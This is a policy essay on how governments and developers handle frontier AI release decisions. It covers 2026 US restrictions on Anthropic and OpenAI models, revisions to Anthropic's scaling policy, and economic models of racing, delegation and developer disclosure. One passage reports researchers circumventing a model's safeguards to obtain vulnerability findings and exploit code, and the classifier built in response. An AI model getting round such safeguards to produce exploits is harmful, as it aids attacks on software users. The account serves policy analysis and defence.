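Winter and Bullock's essay *Radical Optionality* (April 2026) makes the most developed case for government discretion. It assumes that AI might cause a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. It also assumes that governments will inevitably exercise some oversight of AI because of its military uses, and that they need years to build institutions that can do this competently.

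They conclude that governments should spend heavily on their ability to decide well and hold off on restrictions until these are clearly needed. They would have governments collect developers' test results through a secure office, protect employees who reveal dangers, pay enough to recruit technical staff, enlarge CAISI, and set standards to prevent foreign spies from stealing model weights. They regard the burden on developers as tiny. One abandoned federal reporting rule, for example, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They are also little concerned about the cost to taxpayers, since even a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing could be worth paying for.

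Their best example against early rules is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind R1, a leading reasoning model. California would have needed a new law to update its definition of a covered model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency make such updates, and they accept if-then rules as one way to stay flexible.

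Keeping options open is good advice for someone facing an uncertain world, but worse advice for someone whose later choices other people are trying to predict. In the flood-plain example, people build the houses because the government keeps the option of building dams. In the invented example about developers, the option to release an unsafe model reduces society's gain from 65 to 40. *Radical Optionality* covers uncertainty at length but temptation hardly at all. A government could follow the paper's advice on building capacity and still give up in advance the few options it would be better off without.

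Winter and Bullock warn that a government will be too late if it starts building capacity only when the risks are unmistakable. A government that already has the capacity may also be too late if it waits for unmistakable risks before using it.

They left stronger emergency powers out of their proposals because they worried that the powers could be abused. In April, the Defense Department was already in a dispute with Anthropic and, in their view, appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company. Less than eight weeks later, the Commerce Department used export controls against the same company.

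### Mythos Preview and the first refusal

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and chose to give access to only a small group of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. It reasoned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a public release would endanger critical infrastructure, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). The companies used the model to find and patch flaws as part of a programme called Project Glasswing. Winter and Bullock point out that it would probably have been legal to release such a model to everyone without warning.

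The Bloomberg Government editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised Anthropic's process as public-spirited. The public waited nine weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with the strongest safeguards it had ever used. The delay is the best evidence for leaving the decision with developers, because a company held back a valuable product when no law required it to. But it is evidence about only one company, and Anthropic alone decided when to end it.

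The government first intervened in late April, when Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the programme, bringing the total to about 120. The White House opposed this, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic went along with the refusal, although according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), it replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks about adding more parties were continuing.

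The administration published no order, and the refusal never clearly ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about wider access for Glasswing partners, though by then the model in question was Mythos 5. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had any legal basis for the refusal. He also noted that the European Union was pressing for access for its own firms, and wondered whether the White House was motivated by security or by irritation with Europe. Outsiders could not tell, because the administration had published no reasons.

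### Executive Order 14409 and the shutdown

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June on national security grounds, was supposed to give this bargaining a regular process. The order has no end date, and it defines "covered frontier models" as those that reach the National Security Agency's threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

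One clause near the end of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, preserves the powers that departments already have by law. Another provides that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely in court on the order's assurance about licensing.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department's directive cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the concern.

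Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, the shutdown only denied attackers help they could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so the government could repeat the tests.

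Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the directive. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help its evaluators, and computing power for its research. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

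### GPT-5.6 and a permission that nobody gave

While Anthropic's models were offline, the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, citing security. A source told Axios that the government acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release.

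OpenAI agreed, and the limited preview began on 26 June. The administration approved customers case by case, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) found it unclear what made a customer eligible. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by DW that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default". CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

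*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source familiar with the situation who said the government had given OpenAI a green light for the model. A White House official denied this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. On this account, OpenAI delayed its own product voluntarily, so no official has to defend the delay or explain why it ended. This fits poorly with the argument for leaving the decision with elected governments, which depends on voters knowing whom to blame.

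### A framework that companies had to remember

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design a framework for reviewing models before release. They met the deadline but didn't publish the framework. The order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

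On 4 August the White House showed the framework to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The companies could not scan or photograph it, so they have had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source summed up the framework's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean".

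Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended such meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. Officials from several agencies share the review, so no single office is responsible for it. Open models are exempt, so a developer can avoid the review by letting anyone download a model's weights, the only form of release that nobody can undo.

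The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By the end of that month the administration had turned to the voluntary accord, which has no enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". Three weeks later the Pentagon's Emil Michael was threatening export controls against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

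### "No" by default, or "yes" for friends

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued in late June that the order had created a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he predicted that officials would say "no" every time until the government had a standard, because an official who doesn't know what would make a model safe enough will always find it safer to refuse.

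Ball takes the risks of frontier AI seriously but thinks that refusing to allow a release has large downsides. Developers recover much of what they spend on a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Developers also learn how to improve safeguards by watching how millions of people use a model. And if only a small approved group can use the best AI, people who are already powerful gain more power.

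The prediction was too strong. Both models were on general release within about two weeks, even though the government had published no standard, and OpenAI had released its more capable Astra model by early September. The government's answer was closer to a delay than a refusal. Ball was right that developers couldn't know what would end the wait, and a wait of unknown length burdens them even if it turns out to be short.

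Mowshowitz worries more about who gets approval. When officials decide informally, well-connected companies do better, nobody can plan, and corruption becomes easy. Mowshowitz still thinks that a well-designed system of prior approval, limited to the leading developers' largest models, could be right and may soon be necessary. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the list of organisations that get early access as the most neglected feature. Roughly 100 organisations were on the list in August, with no published criteria, and De Mooy expects that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place.

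The secret framework gives large companies a similar advantage. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wants it to publish the text. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that if the government doesn't have to give reasons for withdrawing a model, the developer has nothing to challenge in court.

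Some secrecy is easy to defend. A columnist at Semafor argues that the review exists mainly to give the government a head start on new hacking capabilities, for both attack and defence, and that any government would want to keep this private. Publishing the tests would also help developers train models that pass them without being safer.

This justifies hiding the tests and their results, but not who must take part, how long a review can last or how to appeal. De Mooy, who accepts that officials should classify some technical details, points out that American export rules have long made this distinction. They stated the encryption key length or processor speed that required a licence, while the government classified its assessment methods. An AI threshold would be harder to write, because later training can make a model more dangerous without using much computing power. But a published threshold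 would at least let developers find out in advance whether to expect a review.

### Abrupt restriction instead of leniency

According to the time-inconsistency argument, a government with discretion will be too lenient once a valuable model exists. In 2026 the American government did nearly the opposite. It forced a developer to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, based on evidence the developer considered trivial, and then held back the release of a competing model.

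One possible reason is that officials don't weigh harms and benefits as society would. If a hacker uses a model to shut down a hospital, the public will blame whoever allowed its release, but few people will blame an official for a two-week delay. The quarrel between Anthropic and the administration may also have contributed, although this wouldn't explain the treatment of OpenAI. Winter and Bullock offer a third explanation that fits well. They warned that a government without enough expertise would overreact when it finally noticed the danger. Ball reports that the administration fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and that many of the centre's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring.

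These cases don't refute the theory, because the temptation to release arises when a model is dangerous, valuable and hard to fix. Anthropic dealt with the reported weakness in about two weeks, so the government could insist on the repair and still have the model by July. Nobody yet knows what the government would do if a model needed another year of safety work while customers and generals were asking for it. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that in October Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the task force, argued against a broad slowdown because adversaries would continue. That suggests the government would find a long pause much harder than a short one.

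Nor does strictness alone give developers a reason to be careful. In the earlier example, safety work costs 8 and a release earns the developer 20. Let $p$ be the chance of release if the developer does the work and $q$ the chance if it doesn't. The developer does the work only if

$$20p - 8 > 20q, \quad\text{or}\quad p - q > 0.4.$$

A government that blocks half of all models regardless of what their developers did has $p = q = 0.5$, so developers skip the safety work. A government that allows every safe model and blocks half of the unsafe ones is less strict, but developers do the work because the difference between $p$ and $q$ is 0.5. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, but still lost the model three days after the launch. A developer watching this would have learned that the government can block a model, but very little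 about how to get one approved.

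## Is the obstacle temptation or rivalry?

A strict central banker has to resist a government that wants lower interest rates, but does not risk losing the country's economy to a rival central bank. A developer that keeps a promise to pause may lose its lead to a rival. A cautious institution is a suitable remedy if developers break such promises out of temptation, but perhaps not if they do so out of fear of a rival.

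### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic made the most explicit promise to pause and has since revised it. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into safety levels and required stronger safeguards at each. Anthropic (2023) wrote "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever it could build them faster than it could meet those requirements. A footnote said the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

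The promise lasted almost two and a half years, though Anthropic changed some of the details. In October 2024 it decided that a model able to copy itself and survive on its own was less dangerous than it had thought, so this ability would trigger more tests instead of stricter safeguards. That change is consistent with a response to new information. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But it no longer required the third safety level to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and Anthropic put that level into force the same month. The company explained that these insiders hardly affected the risk because so few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but temptation would also lead a company to narrow a standard just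 when the company has to meet it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the promise in February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what the company recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It gives rivalry as the reason. If one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledges in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a problem it expected.

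Anthropic still makes some conditional promises about models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have contained the risk better than it has. Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless competitor is close behind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has since added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision to the company.

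OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also has a clause about rivals, which lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer. This is close to the excuse that Anthropic's 2023 footnote rejected. The clause fits rivalry better than temptation, since it is triggered by a rival's behaviour rather than by high profits. But it need not reflect fear of losing, because withholding a model protects fewer people if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, and a regulator with no stake in OpenAI might agree to relax the rules for that reason.

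### The pressure to find that a model is safe

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the work on version 3, gives an insider's account of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy required security good enough to stop state-backed thieves once a model could greatly help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this within about two years except by pausing, potentially for years, or by doing something nearly as drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore be "extremely damaging to the company". He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked these capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

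The tests left enough to judgement for this pressure to matter. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a lower threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like". When the evidence is ambiguous, a company that would lose a great deal from one reading is likely to favour the other. This is a temptation that an independent assessor would help to counter. It would exist even without competitors, because a pause would still reduce revenue.

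The rest of Karnofsky's explanation is mostly about rivals and new information. He says slowing down might have been right if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same. He also came to believe that good commitments are harder to write in advance than he had thought, and he doubts a pause by one company would have alarmed anyone. Nine months after Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against biological weapons, it could not show whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic (2026) gives similar reasons in its official announcement, and adds that it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

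Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what it promised. Karnofsky points out that the policy always allowed revision, including when other developers made no similar commitments, but he accepts that Anthropic gave people a different impression. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety commitments.

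Rivalry seems to be the main reason Anthropic eased its safety restrictions, but most of the evidence comes from the company, and fear of a careless competitor is a more respectable motive to give than revenue. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Two later edits are harder to attribute to rivals. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its threshold for automated research meant doubling the overall pace of AI progress, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that a constant pace would not count either, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Both edits make the threshold harder to reach. Less now depends on the threshold than before, and Anthropic gives technical reasons for the edits,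 but an outsider can't tell whether it made them for those reasons or because they were convenient.

### Two firms that share one disaster

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed, adding that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange and ask what makes such coordination hard.

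In their model two firms advance a technology at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's. Pushing the frontier forward creates a hazard of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. The hazard depends only on the leading firm's level, and it disappears once both have stopped. If $\pi(x,y)$ is the profit of a firm at level $x$ whose rival is at level $y$, and $\lambda(t)$ is the hazard when the frontier is at $t$, two tied firms keep racing until

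$$\frac{1}{\pi(t,t)}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}(t,t) \;\le\; \lambda(t).$$

The left-hand side is the proportional gain in profit from advancing a little further while the rival stands still.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firms compete for shares of a fixed prize, and that a firm's share is $1/(1+e^{-0.04(x-y)})$. When they are tied, one more month of progress by one firm raises its share from 50 to about 51 percent, a proportional gain of 2 percent. The monthly hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each month of progress. It matches this gain of 2 percent in month 20, so the firms race until then. The probability of disaster by then is $1-e^{-0.2}$, or 18 percent, and each firm still has half of the prize, so both would have been better off if neither had started.

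The obstacle here is rivalry rather than time inconsistency, because the firms have no earlier plan that they later want to abandon. In month 10 each correctly judges that if it stopped, its rival would carry on. After month 20 a firm would rather stop than continue alone, so each can stop knowing that the other will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that competition never pushes the frontier past this point when firms observe each other perfectly. The frontier also never stops earlier than it would for a firm whose rival had made no progress, which is about month 14 in this example.

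The result changes if a firm learns late that its rival has stopped. With slow enough detection, racing forever can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone, even though racing forever makes disaster certain. A firm that stopped would lose ground while the hazard continued, because its rival wouldn't find out in time to respond. With fast enough detection, both firms eventually stop, but each would like to stop second, so they overshoot by an amount at most roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

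Trust also matters, since a firm may suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh study this in a version of the model where each firm would prefer to stop at once if the other did too. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

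At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make firms less likely to stop. If confirming a rival's stop takes a year, waiting for confirmation means another year of danger, so a firm may prefer to stop without it. If confirmation takes a month, waiting adds little danger, so the firm waits, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is very fast, because a rational rival then follows almost at once. A government that improves monitoring only a little could therefore prevent the early stop it wanted.

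### Firms that can slow down and start again

Real developers can resume after a pause. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this by letting each firm choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed fraction $g$ of full speed, and there is a hazard only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. If capability is already ahead when firms pause, the hazard lasts until safety catches up.

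Each firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$ and they run no risk. If both race, their profits grow at rate $\alpha-\beta$ until disaster strikes. Starting level with safety, they are better off pacing together if

$$\lambda^{\text{eff}} > (1-g)(\alpha-\beta),$$

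where $\lambda^{\text{eff}}$ is the constant hazard that would do as much damage to their profits as the actual, changing one. Suppose $\alpha$ is 5 percent a month, $\beta$ is 3 percent and safety moves at half speed. Racing together adds only 1 percentage point a month to profit growth, so the firms gain from pacing if the effective hazard is above 1 percent. But a firm that breaks away alone adds 2.5 points at first, which is why shared interests may not be enough.

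Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

- When the hazard is low, the firms race, and they can't sustain permanent pacing.
- When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour pacing, but even safety that advances almost at full speed doesn't rule out racing.

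Selfish firms can restrain themselves when the danger is great enough, which is encouraging. But that threshold depends on how the hazard compares with the firms' own lost profits, and society could lose far more. A risk that society would find intolerable might still be in the low region for the firms. An institution is most needed there, whereas credible assurances about the other firm may be enough in the intermediate region.

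Pacing is harder to sustain when a firm's new capabilities stay invisible until deployment, a case Fudenberg and Koh also consider. The longer the capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more it gains by cheating. A pause that covers only release would not address this problem.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the development scenario described above to three competing companies. When they race, development takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend development to 69 months and reduce that probability to 4.1 percent. Requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, without limiting its speed, would reduce it only to 53.6 percent.

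Gan attributes the difference to two forces. One is the contest, because a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win the commercial prize. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality, because each company counts only its own third of the losses. At racing speed, one more month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. The companies discount the future by 0.25 percent a month, so a company that counted a third of the hazard and didn't care about arriving first would accept the delay for a cut of 0.75 points. The companies in the model refuse the delay even though the cut is eleven times that size, so the contest must explain their refusal.

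The contest's share of the extra risk depends on whether it is removed first or second. Removing it first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes less than 40 percent. The average is 65 percent, which falls to 44 percent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

These figures are weaker evidence for rivalry than they seem. Gan assumes that companies spend half their compute on research, then sets the strength of the contest to whatever value produces that choice. An overconfident or impatient chief executive would also make a company hurry, and the model's estimate of the contest's strength would include that effect.

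Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. When one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and if the prize were different, they might not slow at all.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence of how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between Safe development, which advanced them by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which advanced them by 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

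The main predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and a separate measure of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 80 percent higher in the fullest analysis. When both had just played Safe, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely significant ($p = 0.048$) and was not significant when players' first moves were left out ($p = 0.113$).

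The title therefore overstates the findings. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, unlike the risk of a shared disaster. Nobody played without a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition caused the risky choices. The finding that players responded to their opponent's last move is more solid. It suggests that a naturally careful person may still take risks when a rival does, so a cautious institution probably needs a mandate that doesn't depend on its members' temperament.

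### Why a contestant might prefer an aggressive delegate

Rogoff argued for a cautious delegate, but an older argument supports the opposite choice. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling observed that a bargainer can gain by handing the negotiation to an agent who is harder to persuade. Vickers's *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985) and Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) applied the idea to how company owners choose to motivate their managers.

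Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 4 units and earns 16. If one owner instead hires an aggressive manager, who likes sales for their own sake and will produce 6 units, the rival earns most by cutting back to 3. The aggressive manager's firm then earns 18 and the rival earns 9. A restrained manager who produces 3 would earn the firm only 13.5, because the rival would expand to 4.5 and earn 20.25. Both owners therefore want aggressive managers, and once both have them, each firm earns about 11.5.

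The result depends on how the rival responds. Fershtman and Judd also considered firms that choose prices instead of quantities. In that case, a gentler manager charges more, the rival raises its price too, and both firms gain. For AI, the question is whether a rival would respond to a slowdown by slowing down too or by trying to get ahead. In Gan's analysis, companies respond by slowing down a little. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity.

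### When a cautious delegate's stop brings the rival along

Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's papers includes a cautious delegate, so this example is an inference from their first model. It uses the fixed prize from the earlier example and assumes that the firms are so patient that only their final shares and the total probability of disaster matter. Firm A gives the decision to a delegate with a caution weight of 3, and firm B keeps an ordinary manager. The delegate would be content to stop at a tie from month 6.7, when three times the hazard equals the 2 percent gain from advancing.

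| Who decides for A | A stops | B stops | Probability of disaster | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary manager | Month 20 | Month 20 | 18% | 50% |
| A delegate who must stop in month 6.7 whatever B does | Month 6.7 | Month 16.2 | 12% | 41% |
| A delegate who may wait for B | Month 6.7 | Month 6.7 | 2% | 50% |

A delegate who must stop regardless of what B does gives B the lead. B continues for more than nine months, and the risk falls by only a third.

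The delegate who may wait does much better, because B knows the delegate will stop if it does, and so B stops in month 6.7. Stopping gives B half of the prize and a 98 percent chance of avoiding disaster, which is worth 0.49. If B carried on, the delegate would wait until month 14 before stopping alone, and B would get 54 percent of the prize but face a 15 percent chance of disaster, which is worth 0.46.

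An ordinary manager at A could promise to stop after B did, but B wouldn't believe it, because the manager could then carry on to month 16 and take 59 percent of the prize. Rivalry and temptation are both obstacles in this example, since rivalry keeps a firm from stopping first and the temptation to carry on keeps it from following. A cautious delegate removes this temptation, which also makes it safer for the rival to stop first.

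This works only if B can see whether A has stopped, including any work on internal models. B also has to take the hazard seriously, or it has little reason to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, the firm that is behind always races to catch up under pacing, so a leader who pauses should expect to lose some of its lead. A delegate at a firm that is far behind can hardly reduce the risk, because the risk depends only on the leading firm's capability.

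B also has a reason to seem stubborn. If A's delegate stopped first in month 6.7, B could expect 0.52 instead of 0.49. B might therefore appoint someone who really is stubborn, as Schelling would have predicted. Two firms that each wait for the other to stop could race for a long time.

### One company, one country or several

Inside a single company, a cautious institution could decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which would relieve the pressure Karnofsky described. It could also enforce a pause while the company has a clear lead. Anthropic's remaining promises are roughly like this, but Anthropic itself judges whether it is still ahead. Karnofsky admits that companies know little about one another's safeguards and unreleased models, so even an honest judge might be wrong about who is ahead. Unless rivals also held back, an unconditional duty to stop would mostly give them the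 lead.

A national institution could bind every developer in the country and end the contest among them. That would be a large gain while the leading companies are American, but foreign developers would still limit how long the institution could hold those companies back. Gan's common rule adds 51 months to development, while the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need one year to catch up. Both numbers are rough, but the institution could probably insist on safety work and pauses of some months, not on a slowdown lasting years.

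A longer slowdown would need the main rival countries to take part, but not necessarily a world regulator. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their models may also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, two national institutions might be enough, provided each could quickly verify what the other country's developers were doing and was free to let its own resume when they did. But each government might hope to gain by appointing somebody more aggressive to its institution, so an agreement would have to cover both institutions' mandates as well as the length of the pause.

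## What the institution can learn when developers hold the information

Real reviewers usually can't see whether a developer has done its safety work, as the reviewer in the earlier example could. The developer has run the tests, watched the training and read the incident reports, and it largely decides what the reviewer sees. The reviewer can ask questions, but a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to describe it as safe whether or not it is.

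A more cautious reviewer is harder to tempt into approving a release, but it will also learn less from the developer. A developer will be fairly open with a reviewer who would use the information much as it would itself, and less open with one who is likely to use it to refuse a release.

### Why a cautious reviewer learns less

Economists call messages cheap talk if they are free to send and the listener can't check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a sender with a stake in the listener's decision can still credibly say which of a few broad ranges the truth lies in, but nothing more precise.

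In the standard example, applied here to AI, the decision is how widely to release a model, on a scale from 0 (nobody outside the company) to 1 (everybody). The right level, $\theta$, depends on how safe the model is. The developer knows $\theta$, while the reviewer knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The reviewer wants to permit $\theta$, and the developer wants $\theta + b$, where $b$ is the developer's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the level chosen and the level that side wanted.

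The reviewer can't trust exact numbers, because the developer would exaggerate if it did. But with a bias of 0.1, the developer can credibly say whether $\theta$ is below or above 0.3. The reviewer responds with the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose model has $\theta = 0.3$ would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by lying. Developers with safer models prefer 0.65, and those with less safe models prefer 0.15.

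For the developer to be indifferent at every boundary, each range has to be $4b$ longer than the one below it. Claims that a model is very safe are therefore the vaguest, because the developer would like to make them in any case. If there are $N$ ranges, the shortest has length $\frac{1 - 2N(N-1)b}{N}$, so $N$ ranges fit only if

$$2N(N-1)b < 1.$$

The developer can send at most $N$ distinct messages, where $N$ is the largest whole number that satisfies this condition. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven messages, and a bias of 0.1 allows up to two. Once the bias reaches 1/4, only one message is possible, so the reviewer learns nothing.

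A cautious reviewer might want $\theta - 0.1$ instead of $\theta$, which widens its gap with the developer to 0.2. The developer can still send two messages, but the lower one now covers only the bottom tenth of the scale, so the reviewer nearly always receives the higher one. Society's average loss rises from 0.031 to 0.071. A quarter of the increase comes from decisions that are too strict, and the rest comes from lost information. If the reviewer wants $\theta - 0.15$, the developer can tell it nothing, and society's loss is 0.106. A reviewer who shared society's preferences but never spoke to the developer would do better, with a loss of 0.083.

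This can even be a reason to appoint somebody who leans towards the developer. If the developer's bias is 0.3, it can't convey any information to a reviewer who shares society's preferences. A reviewer halfway between them, who wants $\theta + 0.15$, would hear one of two messages, and society's loss would fall from 0.083 to 0.066 even though the reviewer is too lenient. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) identifies cases in which it is best to give control to an intermediary. Rogoff's argument supports appointing someone stricter than society, but it relies on the threat of strictness changing what people do. Here the AI model's safety is already fixed, so the reviewer's caution can't bring about any safety work.

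The 1/4 limit applies to a single message. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) reports that several rounds of conversation can convey some information up to a bias of about 0.35, and that a neutral mediator can help up to 1/2. The mediator hears the developer's report and gives the institution a recommendation that is sometimes deliberately uninformative, which makes honesty less risky for the developer. At a bias of 1/4, the best mediator reduces the institution's loss from 0.083 to 0.063. A testing body could in theory act as the mediator, but a legislature is unlikely to fund one that sometimes withholds information by design.

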